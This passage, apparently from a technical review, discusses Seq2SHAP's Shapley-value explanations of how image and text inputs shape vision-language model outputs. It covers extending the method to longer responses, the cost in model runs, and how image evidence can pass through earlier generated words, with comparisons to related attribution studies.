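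The search used up to 38 LPB evaluations per example and needed about 14,200 explanations. KernelSHAP with 200 coalitions would have taken 2.8 million runs to produce them, fewer than the 5.0 million used to label Seq2SHAP's training data. Seq2SHAP therefore saves runs only if people keep using it on the same model.

In another experiment, adding LPB to the fine-tuning loss of eight models raised their average accuracy on VLind-Bench-LP by 4.5 points over ordinary fine-tuning. The researchers treated the whole question as one player and the whole image as the other, so they could compute exact Shapley values from four model runs instead of using Seq2SHAP. This may be enough for anyone who only wants to compare the influence of text and image.

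### The proposed extension to open-ended text

In an appendix, Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues describe how Seq2SHAP could explain longer responses. The model first writes a response from the full input, always choosing the most probable token. Each position $t$ in the response then gets its own game:

$$v_t(S) = \mathrm{KL}\bigl(p^{(t)}_{\text{text}} \,\|\, p^{(t)}_{\varnothing}\bigr) - \mathrm{KL}\bigl(p^{(t)}_{\text{text}} \,\|\, p^{(t)}_S\bigr)$$

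Each distribution now covers the whole vocabulary and depends on the response tokens before position $t$, which stay fixed. The result is a table of Shapley values with one row per player and one column per response token.

This removes the need for a list of possible answers, because each game involves only the next token. With teacher forcing, a single run per coalition gives the values at all positions. The paper estimates that the longer input adds at most a few percent to each run. That estimate is reasonable for an image of a thousand tokens, but the increase would be larger for the shrunken images in the experiments.

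The Seq2SHAP paper calls the extension to longer responses natural but reports no experiment on it. It postpones that work because yes/no benchmarks have clear correct answers, and because longer responses raise questions about decoding and averaging. Nobody appears to have published a test since.

Separate games for each token do work with slow sampling. *Dr. SHAP-AV* (Cappellazzo, Petridis and Pantic, 2026) applied them to six systems that transcribe speech from sound and lip movements. The players are pieces of the audio and video, and the value is the log-probability of each transcribed token, given the earlier ones. With 2,000 sampled coalitions, audio accounted for 38% to 46% of the total contribution even when noise was ten times as powerful as the speech. Transcription is a favourable case, because each word depends on its own short stretch of the recording. The method has no learned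 explainer, so each new recording needs a new set of runs.

### What the extended explainer would have to learn

In the proposed design, the explainer's last layer outputs $T$ numbers for each prompt token, where $T$ is the length of the response. An ordinary linear layer would need a maximum length and separate learned weights for each position, as in Schwarzenberg and colleagues' explainers, even though the 37th token could be "drone" in one response and "the" in another.

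The plan doesn't mention giving the explainer the response, and the prompt's hidden states don't contain it, because the model computes them before it generates the response. If the model always picks the most probable token, the prompt determines the response, so an explainer could in principle predict it. That would be very hard for long responses, and impossible if the model chose its tokens at random.

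Both problems seem fixable. The run that scores the response also produces hidden states for its tokens. The explainer could take these as inputs and compute a score for each pair of a prompt token and a response token from their vectors. The same weights would then work for responses of any length.

A cosine loss ignores the size of the Shapley values, so a token that the image barely affects would count as much in training as one that depends on it completely. Barely affected tokens seem to be common. In *Not All Tokens See Equally*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the KL divergence between a model's next-token distributions with and without the image as it solved problems about mathematical diagrams. Most tokens had low values and a few had very high ones, so they compressed the values with a logarithm to stop the extremes from dominating. Weighting each position in Seq2SHAP's loss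 by the size of its Shapley values would keep the many barely affected tokens from dominating, but might give too much influence to the extremes.

### Image evidence that passes through earlier words

A more basic difficulty is that the text-only reference, $p_{\text{text}}$, can depend indirectly on the image. For a one-word answer, it is what the model would predict without the image, but later in a longer response it also depends on words the model generated with access to the image.

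Suppose the model responds to the drone statement with "False, because a drone is flying over the soldiers". When the text-only run predicts the word "drone", it has already received "False, because a". Together with the statement, these words can make "drone" a likely next word. The distributions with and without the image are then similar, so the image regions get little credit for "drone", even though the model needed the image to write "False".

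Studies of other models suggest that this happens often. *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (2025) reports that rescoring one caption without its image hardly changed many of the token probabilities, and that the first tokens in each sentence depended most on the image. In *Look Again, Think Slowly* (2025), the difference between predictions with and without the image fell sharply as responses to exam-style questions grew longer.

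LPB could rise along the response even when a model describes the image correctly, because its later words follow from its earlier ones. This complicates one use that Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues suggest for the extension, which is to plot LPB along the response to reveal a model that starts from the image and drifts towards its language prior. Averaging LPB over all positions would also dilute the contribution of the few words for which the image mattered.

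*Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how much credit can be lost when a method measures only direct influence on the answer. The relevant part of the image was a police officer's cap, which such a method ranked 164th out of 176 image patches. Following the strongest path through the model's written reasoning raised it to 51st, and adding up all the paths raised it to 2nd. The paper's method, VTRACE, computes these paths from attention, much as CAGE passes credit back through a response. It then uses exact two-player Shapley values to set the balance between image and text for the whole response, which takes four teacher-forced runs.

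The same issue arises with sound. In *How Audio-Visual LLMs Build Their Words*, Cascone, Fraenza and colleagues (2026) split the score of each word in a caption among the video, the audio, the prompt and the words already written. For words describing sounds in MiniCPM-o 4.5, the earlier words received 35% of the score and the audio only 4%. Some of that 35% may have come from the audio, since earlier words can carry information about a sound. The shares varied widely across the nine models tested, and in some the earlier words had a negative share.

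Seq2SHAP could avoid the problem by treating the whole response as one game and using the response's total log-probability as the value. The picture would then get credit for "False", and the later words wouldn't need separate explanations. But this would measure support for the response instead of the pull towards a text-only answer, and it couldn't show which part of the image led to which word.

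Another option is to train a second model to predict what the first would write when part of its input is missing. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) trains one language model to predict whether removing chosen tokens would change another model's answer, and what the new answer would be. The predictions are text, so this method needs no fixed list of answers. But each prediction covers only one coalition, so estimating Shapley values this way would still take many runs of the explainer. It would save computation only if the explainer were much smaller than the model it explains.
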